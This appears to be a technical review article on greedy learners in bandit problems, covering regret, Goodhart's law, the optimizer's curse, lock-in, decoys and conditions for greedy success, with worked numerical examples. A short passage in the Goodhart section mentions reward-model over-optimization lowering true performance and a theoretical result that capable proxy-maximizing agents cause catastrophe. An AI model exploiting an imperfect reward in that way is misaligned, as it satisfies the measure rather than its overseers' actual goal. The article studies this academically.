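# Learning agents that act greedily on their own value estimates: lock-in, Goodhart effects and safety

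## How a learner's estimates decide what it sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Many such agents keep a value estimate for each action, which is a current guess of how much reward the action will bring. A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its estimates come from the rewards it has seen, and those rewards depend on the actions it has taken, so an error in the estimates can keep the learner from making the observations that would reveal the error.

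The simplest setting in which this happens is the bandit problem, which *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces to a 1952 paper by the statistician Herbert Robbins. A learner faces several actions, or "arms" (after the levers of slot machines), each with an unknown average reward. In every round it pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. A doctor assigning each new patient to one of two treatments has this problem, and so does a website choosing an advertisement for each visitor. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that collecting informative data then competes with earning high reward. Exploration means taking an action partly for the information it gives, despite a lower expected reward now. A greedy learner never explores on purpose. Even *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), which defends the greedy rule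 for problems with many arms, acknowledges that the learner may sample the best arm once and never return to it.

Researchers score bandit learners by their regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. After T rounds, regret equals T times the best arm's average reward, minus the sum of the average rewards of the arms the learner pulled. Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and another 0.5. A learner that settles on the worse arm loses 0.1 per round, or 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000. This regret is called linear because it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Some regret is unavoidable, since a learner has to pull inferior arms to find out that they are inferior. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* reports that the lowest achievable regret grows with the logarithm of T, and at that rate the average loss per round shrinks towards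 zero.

Data also depends on behaviour well beyond bandits. An agent that learns from on-policy data learns from what its own current behaviour produces, whereas a program that learns to label photographs from a fixed collection sees the same photographs whatever it guesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of adjusting language models, uses on-policy data. In the procedure that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the language model samples responses from its current distribution, a learned reward model scores them, and an update shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. The next batch comes from the updated model, so a type of response that it has almost stopped producing will get almost no scores, good or bad.

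### Goodhart's law and two different proxies

Discussions of optimization against an imperfect measure usually start from Goodhart's law, in its common wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was more specific in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

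- Regressional: selecting for a high score on the measure also selects for the noise that separates the measure from the goal.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may misread any gale beyond its design tolerance.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the grades without adding to anyone's learning.
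- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure, as in the (perhaps legendary) story of the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The regressional variant matters most for greedy learners. It models the measure M as the goal G plus noise. A very high M usually reflects both a high G and a lucky draw of noise, so G will tend to fall short of M. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance, the best guess of G is half of M. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. With normal noise it need not do harm, because a higher M still goes with a higher G on average. According to results that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews, an error distribution with heavier tails, where very large errors are more common, can make further optimization useless, and still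 heavier tails can make it lower G.

The faulty measure may be the reward itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing against an imperfect reward model eventually reduced performance under a stronger, "gold-standard" reward model. In the theoretical model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy was specified with an astronomical number of bits. The paper also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the status quo with a modestly detailed proxy.

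A greedy learner can fail even when its reward is correct. In that case, the goal is an action's true average reward, and the proxy is the learner's estimate of it from the rewards it has seen. Trying the action more often improves the estimate but doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing, so the two failures need different remedies.

### The optimizer's curse

When a decision maker picks the option with the highest noisy estimate, that option is predictably worth less than its estimate on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes this disappointment in decision analysis, the formal comparison of options by estimated value. In its opening example, a decision maker chooses the highest-estimated of three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages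 0.85, so the chosen option disappoints by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. The expected disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect is general. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, or the decision maker would not have chosen it. Its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. When estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

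Expected disappointment is greatest when all options have the same true value, although the decision maker then loses nothing by choosing any of them. When the true values lie further apart, the disappointment shrinks and the choice is more often right. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original article's figures for this case, which a simulation error had made too small. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the article had 0.22), and the decision maker finds the best option 73% of the time. For −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Errors that all the options share, such as one common estimate of the oil in a field, also weaken the effect because they raise or lower every estimate together.

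Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule, then choose the option with the highest combined value. If the prior is correct, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim questions where the necessary probability distributions would come from in practice.

### Three pulls of two arms

Unlike a decision analyst who chooses once, a learner chooses repeatedly, and each choice adds to the data it uses for the next one. A bandit problem with two arms and three pulls is enough to show the difference.

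Each arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. The learner pulls each arm once, then gives a third pull to the arm that paid more, tossing a coin if they paid the same. Its value estimate for an arm is the average of the rewards it has seen from that arm. The first two pulls have four equally likely outcomes:

| First rewards of the two arms | Chosen arm's estimate at the moment of choice | Chosen arm's average after the third pull (expected) | Other arm's average |
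|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean of the four | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

When the learner chooses an arm, its estimate for that arm averages 0.75, although the arm's true average reward is only 0.5. This is the optimizer's curse with two options. The third pull yields 0.5 on average, which lowers the chosen arm's average estimate to 0.625 and removes half of the overestimate. The other arm's estimate averages 0.25 and stays there because the learner collects no more data on it.

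Each arm is equally likely to be chosen for the third pull, so after three pulls in total, an arm's recorded average is (0.625 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.4375 in expectation, below the true 0.5. Before the third pull, the expected average is (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5, which is unbiased. The third reward is also an unbiased draw. The bias comes from the rule for placing the third pull, which gives an arm a second pull with probability 3/4 if its first reward was 1 but only 1/4 if it was 0.

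The example is a slight variant of one in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017), where ties go to the first arm instead of being broken by a coin toss. If the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities p and q, the bias of the first arm's average in that version is −½ × p(1 − p) × q. For p = q = 0.5 this is −0.0625, the same as with the coin toss.

### Why underestimates last

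Nie and colleagues prove that the pattern holds far more widely. Their theorem needs two conditions on the rule that picks arms. Other things equal, a better record for an arm must never make the rule less likely to pick it. When the rule does not pick an arm, that arm's results must not affect which of the other arms it picks. Under these conditions, the expected recorded average of each arm at any fixed time is at most its true mean, and it is strictly lower whenever the number of pulls depends on the arm's own results. As in the table, an arm with a lucky start gets more pulls, which bring its average back towards the true mean, while an arm with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average stays low.

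The theorem also covers rules that explore, such as epsilon-greedy, which picks an arm at random in a small fraction of rounds. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, however, the bias of epsilon-greedy almost vanished over long runs, whereas the greedy rule still had a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 rounds with two arms whose true means were 1.0 and 0.75. In 10,000 runs with five arms, the greedy rule had underestimated at least three of the arms in about two thirds of the runs by round 100. Nie and colleagues also propose a statistical correction for such data. It removed nearly all of the bias, but it requires knowing the selection rule and adding some randomness to the choices.

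This result is compatible with the optimizer's curse because both biases occur in the same data. The arm that currently looks best probably looks better than it is, but which arm that is varies from run to run, and each particular arm is underrated on average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the result misleading for practitioners because it concerns a fixed arm at a fixed time. They show that sampling promising arms more often pushes recorded averages down, while stopping an experiment on good results, or reporting the arm that looks best at the end, pushes them up, so the net bias can have either sign. For a fixed arm, they show that the bias exactly equals minus the covariance between the arm's recorded average and its number of pulls, divided by the expected number of pulls. In the three-pull example,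 the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, which again gives a bias of −0.0625.

Psychologists and organization theorists have also described this asymmetry. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) notes that people go back to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a poor meal, so an undeserved bad impression is less likely to be corrected than an undeserved good one.

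A learner's estimates can be biased even if it never avoids an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that takes two samples from an option with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then takes ten more samples if the average is positive and one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of such learners end below zero. Continued sampling would eventually remove this bias, but a greedy learner may stop sampling the option. Denrell proves that the beliefs of Bayesian learners with a correct prior are right on average across learners. But if rewards and the prior are normally distributed and more favorable early beliefs lead to more samples, most of these learners still end up below the prior mean, while a minority end up further above it.

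Lock-in, in which a learner settles permanently on a worse action because it lacks the data that would correct the mistake, comes mainly from underestimates. Suppose the learner in the earlier example, where the arms pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, overrates the worse arm at 0.8. It pulls that arm repeatedly, and the estimate falls towards 0.5. If its estimate of the better arm is anywhere above 0.5, it eventually switches. It can stay with the worse arm for good only if it rates the better arm at 0.5 or lower, which is at least 0.1 too low. An overestimate can lead the learner to choose the worse arm at first, but in a bandit problem its own pulls correct the error. Overestimates can do more lasting damage in methods such as Q-learning, which build estimates from other estimates. "Goodhart" is therefore a good name for the inflated estimate of the chosen arm, because selecting on a noisy measure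 favours estimates that are too high. It fits lock-in less well, because the estimate that causes lock-in is too low and belongs to an arm the learner has stopped selecting.

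## Proofs that greedy choice can get stuck

In this example, the same two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. A greedy learner pulls each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the higher recorded average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, the better arm gives 0 on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The worse arm's average then always stays above 0, while the better arm's average stays at 0, so the learner never pulls the better arm again. These runs alone bring the learner's expected regret to at least 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round.

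The full probability of lock-in is higher because both arms return 0 at first in another 20% of runs. If the learner breaks ties with a coin toss, it then picks at random until one arm returns 1, and stays with that arm for good. The worse arm returns 1 first with probability 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.45, which brings the total to at least 0.29. By the same reasoning, the learner settles permanently on the better arm in at least 40% of runs, but its expected regret is still linear.

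Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, cite such failures as a key reason bandit research concentrates on exploration. But the example relies on the learner starting with very little data. With ten samples of each arm, the probability that the better arm returns 0 every time is only 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. The example also assumes that pulling one arm gives no information about the other. Later proofs drop both restrictions.

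### Early results on incomplete learning

Economists and statisticians studied lock-in as "incomplete learning". In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild analysed a shop that does not know how well its product sells at different prices. He showed that even if the shop experiments optimally, weighing future profit against present cost, it can settle on the wrong price forever, because at some point another test costs more than the shop expects to gain from it. Brezzi and Lai later proved a similar result for bandit problems in which future rewards count for less than present ones. They traced it to "endogenous" data, meaning data that the learner's own choices generate.

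A greedy learner does not experiment, so it can get stuck more easily. Lai and Robbins (1982) showed that a controller can get stuck when it repeatedly refits a linear model by least squares and acts on the result. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012) and den Boer and Zwart (2014) showed the same for sellers who face a linear demand curve. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues point out in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) that these proofs cover learners that start with just one or two samples, and show only that the probability of failure is positive, without estimating it.

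### A seller with the wrong demand curve

A pricing problem shows how a learner can keep a wrong belief because its observations agree with it. Suppose a seller sells 10 − p units a day at price p. Revenue is p × (10 − p), which reaches its maximum of 25 at a price of 5. The seller wrongly believes that demand is 16 − 4p, which would make revenue p × (16 − 4p) and the best price 2. The seller therefore charges 2 and expects to sell 8 units. True demand at that price is also 10 − 2 = 8, so the seller earns 16 a day, as predicted, which is 9 less than at the true best price.

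Many other beliefs have the same property. A seller who believes that demand is a − bp will charge a/(2b) and expect to sell a/2 units. The prediction is correct if a = 20b/(b + 1), so there is one such belief for every slope b. The true curve has b = 1, and the seller above believes b = 4. With b = 1/4, the seller believes that demand is 4 − p/4, charges 8, sells the expected 2 units and again earns 16. The price can therefore get stuck too high as well as too low. Game theorists call an equilibrium based on beliefs of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium.

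Charging another price for a single day could expose the error. At a price of 3, the belief 16 − 4p predicts sales of 4 units, while true demand is 7. If sales had no random variation, sales at any two prices would determine the true demand line. The error can therefore last only if the seller has never varied the price, or if noise distorted sales at the earlier prices.

Suppose daily sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 units, and the seller starts by charging 1 and then 3. Average sales at these prices are 9 and 7. If the first day happens to bring 3 units more than average and the second day 3 fewer, both errors of ordinary size, the seller records 12 and 4. The line fitted through these two points is 16 − 4p, so the seller moves to a price of 2. Because 2 is the midpoint of the two earlier prices, further sales at 2 can raise or lower the fitted line but cannot change its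 slope. If the seller uses only whole-number prices, 2 remains the best price according to the fitted line as long as average recorded sales stay between 4 and 12. The average starts at 8, and true demand at this price is also 8, so the seller is almost certain to stay at 2 forever. Den Boer and Zwart's remedy, "controlled variance pricing", forces the seller to keep varying the price.

### How likely failure is with more starting data

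Banihashem and colleagues estimate how likely lock-in is when the learner starts with a larger record. In their model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between two products after seeing the results of all earlier purchases. Each purchase gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the first customer already has N₀ samples of each product. Nobody buys a product for the benefit of later customers. If every customer picks the product with the higher average reward, together they behave exactly like one greedy learner.

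The model also allows for customers who don't judge products exactly by their averages. Each customer scores each product and buys the one with the higher score. The score can be anywhere within √(η/n) of the product's average, where n is the number of samples and η is a fixed number. With η = 1 and 100 samples, the score can be up to 0.1 above or below the average. An optimist uses the top of this range, a pessimist uses the bottom, and a greedy customer uses the average itself, which corresponds to η = 0. The range is a confidence interval that, for a given number of samples, contains the true average reward with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), which is 73% for η = 1.

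The main theorem holds for any way of choosing scores within these ranges. It gives a lower bound on the probability that no customer ever buys the better product:

p ≥ c₁ × √((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−c₂(η + N₀Δ²))

Here Δ is the gap between the products' true average rewards, and c₁ and c₂ are unspecified positive constants. The bound requires that the true averages are not too close to 0 or 1 and that N₀ is large enough relative to η. For fixed N₀ and Δ, the probability of failure is at least e^(−O(η)), where O(η) is at most a constant times η. This lower bound does not depend on the number of customers, so expected regret grows linearly with that number.

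For greedy customers, the bound is proportional to e^(−c₂N₀Δ²)/√N₀. While N₀ is below roughly 1/Δ², which is 100 samples of each product for a gap of 0.1, the exponential factor stays moderate and the bound falls only as 1/√N₀. For 100 samples, the argument from the opening example, in which every early sample of the better arm is 0, would give a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, whereas the bound of Banihashem and colleagues is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1. With many more samples than 1/Δ², the starting data usually show which product is better, and the bound shrinks exponentially. A smaller gap therefore raises the guaranteed chance of failure, although customers then lose less from each wrong purchase.

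The proof combines two unlucky events:

- The better product's average over its N₀ starting samples falls below some threshold q₁.
- The worse product's running average never falls below a higher threshold q₂, which is itself slightly below that product's true average.

If q₂ exceeds q₁ by more than 2√(η/N₀), even the highest permitted score for the better product is below the lowest permitted score for the worse one. No customer then buys the better product, so its record never changes. The two events concern different products, so they are independent and their probabilities can be multiplied. For the first event, the proof uses a lower bound on how often an average of N₀ samples strays far from its mean. The second event must hold in every future round, but its probability is still positive because an average of many samples rarely strays far. Banihashem and colleagues show that the probability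 of the second event is at least proportional to the distance between q₂ and the true average.

### Pessimism, optimism and randomness

A pessimist distrusts a product that looks good on little evidence, but also penalizes a product that customers have stopped buying. Suppose the better product has an average of 0.50 from 25 samples and the worse one an average of 0.45 from 100. A greedy customer would buy the better product. A pessimist with η = 1 subtracts 0.2 from the first average and 0.1 from the second, gets 0.30 and 0.35, and buys the worse product. As the worse product keeps selling, its penalty shrinks, while the better product's penalty stays the same. Banihashem and colleagues prove that pessimists, even when they differ in how pessimistic they are, face the same lower bound on failure as greedy customers.

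An optimist with η = 1 would score the same products at 0.70 and 0.55 and buy the better one. Optimism gives products that have rarely been tried a bonus, which shrinks only when somebody tries them. A fixed amount of optimism can still fail, because bad enough early results can outweigh the bonus. UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm for bandit problems, uses a much wider interval, with η proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds T, so its regret grows only logarithmically.

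Not every customer has to be an optimist. Suppose each customer is an optimist with probability q, and the others choose any scores within the permitted ranges. For a fixed gap, expected regret is then at most on the order of

T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q

where Ω(η) stands for at least a constant times η. The first term still grows with the number of customers, but greater optimism makes it exponentially smaller. The second term is the cost of waiting for enough optimists to arrive. If 5% of customers are optimists, it is 20 times as large as when all of them are, but it does not grow with T. Optimists buy the better product often enough to correct its record, and since everyone sees that record, even pessimists then switch to it. This depends on the shared record, so the result would not carry over to customers who learn only from their own purchases.

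Simulations by Banihashem and colleagues agree with the theory. The researchers used pairs of arms with average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, and of 0.51 and 0.49, and ran each setting 1,000 times for 1,000 rounds. The failure rate was substantial and rose as the scores moved from optimistic to greedy to pessimistic. More strongly optimistic agents also failed, though less often, in runs of 10,000 rounds.

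A learner that chooses partly at random can also avoid permanent lock-in. In *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022) rate each arm by its estimated reward plus a premium for the information that pulling it would bring. Their rule picks an arm at random, with higher-rated arms more likely. They prove that, under conditions that include bounded expected rewards, the learner's uncertainty shrinks to zero with probability 1. They do not analyse the rule's regret.

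### Greedy choice with a correct prior

A greedy learner can get stuck even if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule instead of relying on simple averages. Banihashem and colleagues consider such a learner with a correct prior, meaning that the arms' true average rewards are drawn from the distribution the learner assumes. Suppose the prior expectation is 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2. The probability that the learner never tries arm 2 is then at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, however many rounds it plays. Unlike the earlier bound, this one has no unspecified constants.

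The proof tracks the learner's estimate of arm 1's advantage over arm 2, which starts at 0.1. New data can move the estimate up or down, but with a correct prior the movements average out to zero. Suppose each run stops when the learner first switches to arm 2, or at the end if it never does. The average estimate at the stopping point is still 0.1. The estimate is zero or negative in runs where the learner switches, so the runs without a switch must account for the whole positive average. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate can never exceed 1, and at least 10% of runs must have no switch.

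Never trying arm 2 is harmless when arm 1 is better, but Banihashem and colleagues show that expected regret is linear if the prior's probability density stays above some positive minimum. Such a prior allows cases in which arm 2 is clearly better and the learner never finds out, so a learner that updates its beliefs correctly still needs to explore.

### Decoys and self-identifiability

The customers in this model of two products can infer nothing about one product from purchases of the other, at least when they use averages. The seller in the pricing example could draw such inferences because it knew that demand followed a straight line. Slivkins and colleagues analyse the general problem, in which the learner knows a set F of possible reward functions, each of which gives an average reward for every arm. One of them, f\*, is the true function, but the learner does not know which. In each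 round, the greedy learner finds the function in F that best fits its data by least squares and pulls the arm with the highest average reward under that function. The main results assume that F is finite, each function has a single best arm, and the noise in the rewards is normally distributed.

A decoy is a false function in F that the learner can keep acting on without finding the mistake. Let a\* be the truly best arm. A function f_dec with best arm a_dec is a decoy for f\* if

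f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*).

The decoy thus predicts the correct reward for the arm it recommends, but that arm is inferior. In the pricing example, the belief 16 − 4p is a decoy for the true curve 10 − p. Both give a revenue of 16 at a price of 2, while the best price would earn 25.

Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if, for every inferior arm, knowing its exact average reward is enough to show that it is inferior. Formally, if a is an inferior arm, every function f in F with f(a) = f\*(a) gives some other arm a value higher than f(a). A problem is self-identifiable exactly when f\* has no decoy in F. If the condition fails for an inferior arm, some function in F matches f\* on that arm and gives it the highest value, and that function is a decoy.

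Whether a problem is self-identifiable can depend on which function is true. Suppose there are two arms and F contains only two functions, with average rewards (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). If the truth is (0.5, 1), the first arm is inferior. A learner that pulls it finds an average of 0.5, which rules out the other function, and switches to the second arm. If the truth is (2, 1), then (0.5, 1) is a decoy. A learner that believes it pulls the second arm, receives 1 on average as expected, and learns nothing about the first arm. By contrast, a problem with two arms whose average rewards add up to a known total is always self-identifiable, because each arm's average reveals the other's.

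### When greedy choice succeeds and when it fails

The central theorem of Slivkins and colleagues has two parts, one for self-identifiable problems and one for problems with a decoy. Both use the function gap Γ. For a function f, Γ(f) is the smallest non-zero difference between f and any other function in F on any arm. A small gap means some functions are hard to tell apart.

**Success.** If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most

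T₀ + (K/Γ(f\*))² × O(log t)

where K is the number of arms and T₀ is the number of rounds of starting data. This holds for any starting data. The proof shows that the learner cannot pull an inferior arm too often. After a number of pulls on the order of K log t / Γ(f\*)², the arm's recorded average is very probably within Γ(f\*)/2 of its true average. Any function that is wrong about this arm then fits the data worse than the true function does, so the best-fitting function must be right about it. By self-identifiability, a function that is right about the arm rates another arm higher. The greedy learner therefore stops pulling the inferior arm.

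**Failure.** Suppose instead that f\* has a decoy and that the starting data contain one sample of each arm. Then, with probability at least e^(−O(K/Γ(f_dec)²)), the learner pulls the decoy's arm in every later round, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. As in the proof for two products, this happens when two independent events both occur. The starting sample of every other arm lands within Γ(f_dec)/2 of the decoy's prediction, and the recorded average of the decoy's arm always stays within Γ(f_dec)/2 of its true average. The decoy then fits the data better than any other function in every round, so the learner keeps pulling its arm and never samples the others again.

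The probability that the theorem guarantees can be extremely small. Take two arms whose possible average rewards are multiples of 0.1, so that Γ = 0.1. Then K/Γ² = 200, and if the unspecified constant were 1, the guaranteed probability would be e^(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a simulation to detect. The real probability can be far higher. It was at least 0.29 in the opening example, where rewards were 0 or 1. The proof requires every starting sample to land close to the decoy's prediction, but with unrelated arms, any sample that makes the better arm look bad enough would also get the agent stuck. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be very small and suggest better estimates for particular problems as future work.

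The two halves also treat starting data differently. The theorem counts greedy choice as a success if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds whatever the starting data, but as a failure if regret is linear for some starting data. A learner with a large and varied record may therefore do well on a problem that the theorem classes as a failure. The earlier bound for two products is more informative about such a learner because it includes N₀. The theorem also describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, and over a short horizon exploration may lose more reward than it gains.

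Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a problem is self-identifiable, any algorithm has sublinear regret as long as it stops pulling arms that its data have shown, with high confidence, to be inferior. Greedy choice therefore achieves sublinear regret only on problems where a very wide range of algorithms would too, so its success there owes little to the greedy rule. This comparison concerns the long-run growth of regret, though, and two algorithms with sublinear regret may still lose very different amounts along the way.

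### Decoys in common bandit problems

Slivkins and colleagues then look for decoys in several standard types of bandit problem. To keep F finite, they restrict rewards or parameters to a grid of evenly spaced values. They find decoys for almost all instances, leaving out those near certain boundaries.

In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose there are two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and the arms include every combination of 1 and −1. The best arm is (1, 1), which earns 0.7. Changing the arm's sign for the smaller weight gives (1, −1), which earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Under the false weights 0.2 and −0.1, the best arm is (1, −1), with a predicted reward of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This prediction is correct, so the false weights are a decoy. The same construction works with more weights, provided that the second-best combination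 of signs earns enough for the grid to contain suitable false weights. With two weights, this condition excludes only cases where the weights are nearly equal in size.

A Lipschitz bandit has arms with known distances between them, and the rewards of two arms can differ by at most their distance. This assumption is weaker than linearity, which makes decoys even easier to find. For any inferior arm with a positive average reward, there is a decoy that matches the arm's true reward and falls in every direction as fast as the distances allow, down to a minimum of zero. The arm is the peak of this false function, so it can trap the learner even if it is much worse than the best arm.

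In a polynomial bandit, the arms are points on a line and the average reward is a polynomial function of position. The decoy is the true curve moved sideways and lowered until its peak touches the true curve. Suppose the true reward at position x is 0.8 − (x − 0.5)², which peaks at 0.8 when x = 0.5. If the arms are 0.1 apart, moving the curve one step to the left gives a decoy with a peak of 0.79 at x = 0.4. A learner that follows this decoy loses only 0.01 per round, so "linear regret" can describe a very small loss per round. Moving the curve three steps to the left gives a decoy with a peak of 0.71 at x = 0.2, and a learner that follows it loses 0.09 per round.

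Slivkins and colleagues prove a similar but incomplete result without the restriction to a grid, for infinite sets of reward functions and a finite number of arms. Greedy choice succeeds if even an approximate value for an inferior arm's reward shows that the arm is inferior. It can fail if there is a decoy and all functions sufficiently close to the decoy also belong to F. Some problems meet neither condition. The learner's estimates may now keep changing as it switches between infinitely many best-fitting functions, but it still gets stuck if all of them recommend the same inferior arm.

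The theory also covers learners that observe more than their own reward. Decoys are then harder to construct, because a decoy has to correctly predict everything the learner sees when it acts as if the decoy were true. Cohen and Treetanthiploet describe a choice between an arm with an unknown average reward and an arm that always gives a reward of 1, where the learner sees the first arm's reward whether or not it picks that arm. Any false belief about the first arm will eventually conflict with these observations, so there is no decoy and no reason to explore. Varied contexts (differences between cases that the learner sees before it chooses) can remove decoys in a similar way.

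## Proofs and tests showing that greedy choice can be enough

A greedy learner gets stuck when nothing leads it to try the action it underrates. In many applications, differences between cases lead it to try that action. Patients, for example, differ in age, weight and test results, so a treatment that looks inferior for one patient may look best for the next. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a description of each case, called the context, before choosing, and each arm's average reward depends on that context. Most positive results about greedy choice in this setting concern the linear version, where the average reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context and the learner has to estimate the weights.

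### Varied contexts

Suppose a new drug's advantage over the standard treatment is θ × x, where x is a blood marker that ranges evenly from −1 to 1 across patients. The true θ is 1, so the drug helps patients with a positive x and harms the others. A hospital knows how patients do under the standard treatment and gives each patient whichever treatment currently looks better. After some unlucky early results, it estimates θ at −0.5 and gives the drug only to patients with a negative x. It expects them to do better than on the standard treatment, but they do worse, and their results pull the estimate up towards 1. If every patient had x = 1, the hospital would give nobody the drug at that same estimate, so it would never discover its mistake.

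Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi proved that greedy choice succeeds in linear problems with two arms if the contexts are diverse enough. Their conditions imply that any linear decision rule gives each arm at least a fixed share of the cases. The drug example fits because every nonzero estimate of θ assigns the drug to half of the patients. A problem in which one treatment is best for everybody does not fit.

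Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, need weaker conditions. They let an adversary choose the contexts, even in response to everything the learner has done, and then add a small random shift to each number. The shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If all arms share the same d weights, the greedy learner's regret after T rounds is, with high probability, at most on the order of

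√(Td) / σ²

up to logarithmic factors, without any starting data. The loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The guarantee can take a long time to become useful, however. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below T only when T exceeds d/σ⁴. With ten weights, that is 100,000 rounds for σ = 0.1 and a billion for σ = 0.01.

The learner sees rewards only for the options it picks, so its data are a biased sample. The proof shows that the random shifts still leave some variation in every direction within this sample. Every weight therefore affects the observed rewards, so least squares can estimate them all.

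If each arm has its own weights, the learner can't use data on one arm to estimate another, and a bad start can again make it avoid an arm. Kannan and colleagues show that the learner then needs some starting data on every arm. The amount needed grows as σ shrinks but does not depend on T, whereas algorithms that explore first and exploit later normally need an exploration phase that grows with T. With too little of this data, regret on some simple problems is linear in T with constant probability, despite the random shifts.

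*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) improves on such guarantees under additional assumptions, according to *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*. The latter paper also expresses doubt that contexts are diverse enough in many practical problems.

### Contexts that vary too little

Slivkins and colleagues explain these results in terms of decoys. A decoy is a false reward model that makes an inferior action look best and correctly predicts that action's reward. A linear contextual bandit has no decoys if each arm's contexts vary, even slightly, in every direction and independently of the other arms' contexts. The rewards the learner sees then determine all the weights, whatever rule it follows, so a false model cannot keep predicting those rewards correctly.

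Variation in one arm's context may not correct a greedy learner's false belief about another arm. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 times the first number in an arm's context plus 1 times the second. Arm 1 has the context (x, 0), with x varying between −1 and 1, and arm 2 always has the context (0, 1). Arm 2's average reward is therefore always 1, while arm 1's is never more than 0.5. A learner that has the first weight right but takes the second to be −1 expects arm 2 to earn −1, so it always picks arm 1. Its predictions for arm 1 are correct for every x, so it never finds evidence against its belief about the second weight. This is a special case of a construction by Slivkins and colleagues.

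Linearity matters as much as variation. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all Lipschitz contextual bandits, where the learner assumes only that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards, have decoys. The decoys take the same form as in Lipschitz bandits without contexts, and one exists for any rule that earns a positive but suboptimal reward in every context. Under the Lipschitz assumption, data from the chosen actions restrict predictions only for nearby actions, whereas in a linear problem they can determine the weights used to predict rewards for all actions.

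### Many near-equal arms

Greedy choice can also do well without contexts if good arms are common. Suppose 20 arms are nearly as good as the best, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting through its early results without a bad average. The probability that all 20 fail is about one in a million. The learner will probably settle on an arm that is not quite the best, but it loses little per round. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) calls this effect "free exploration" because the learner drops disappointing arms and moves on to others without deliberately exploring.

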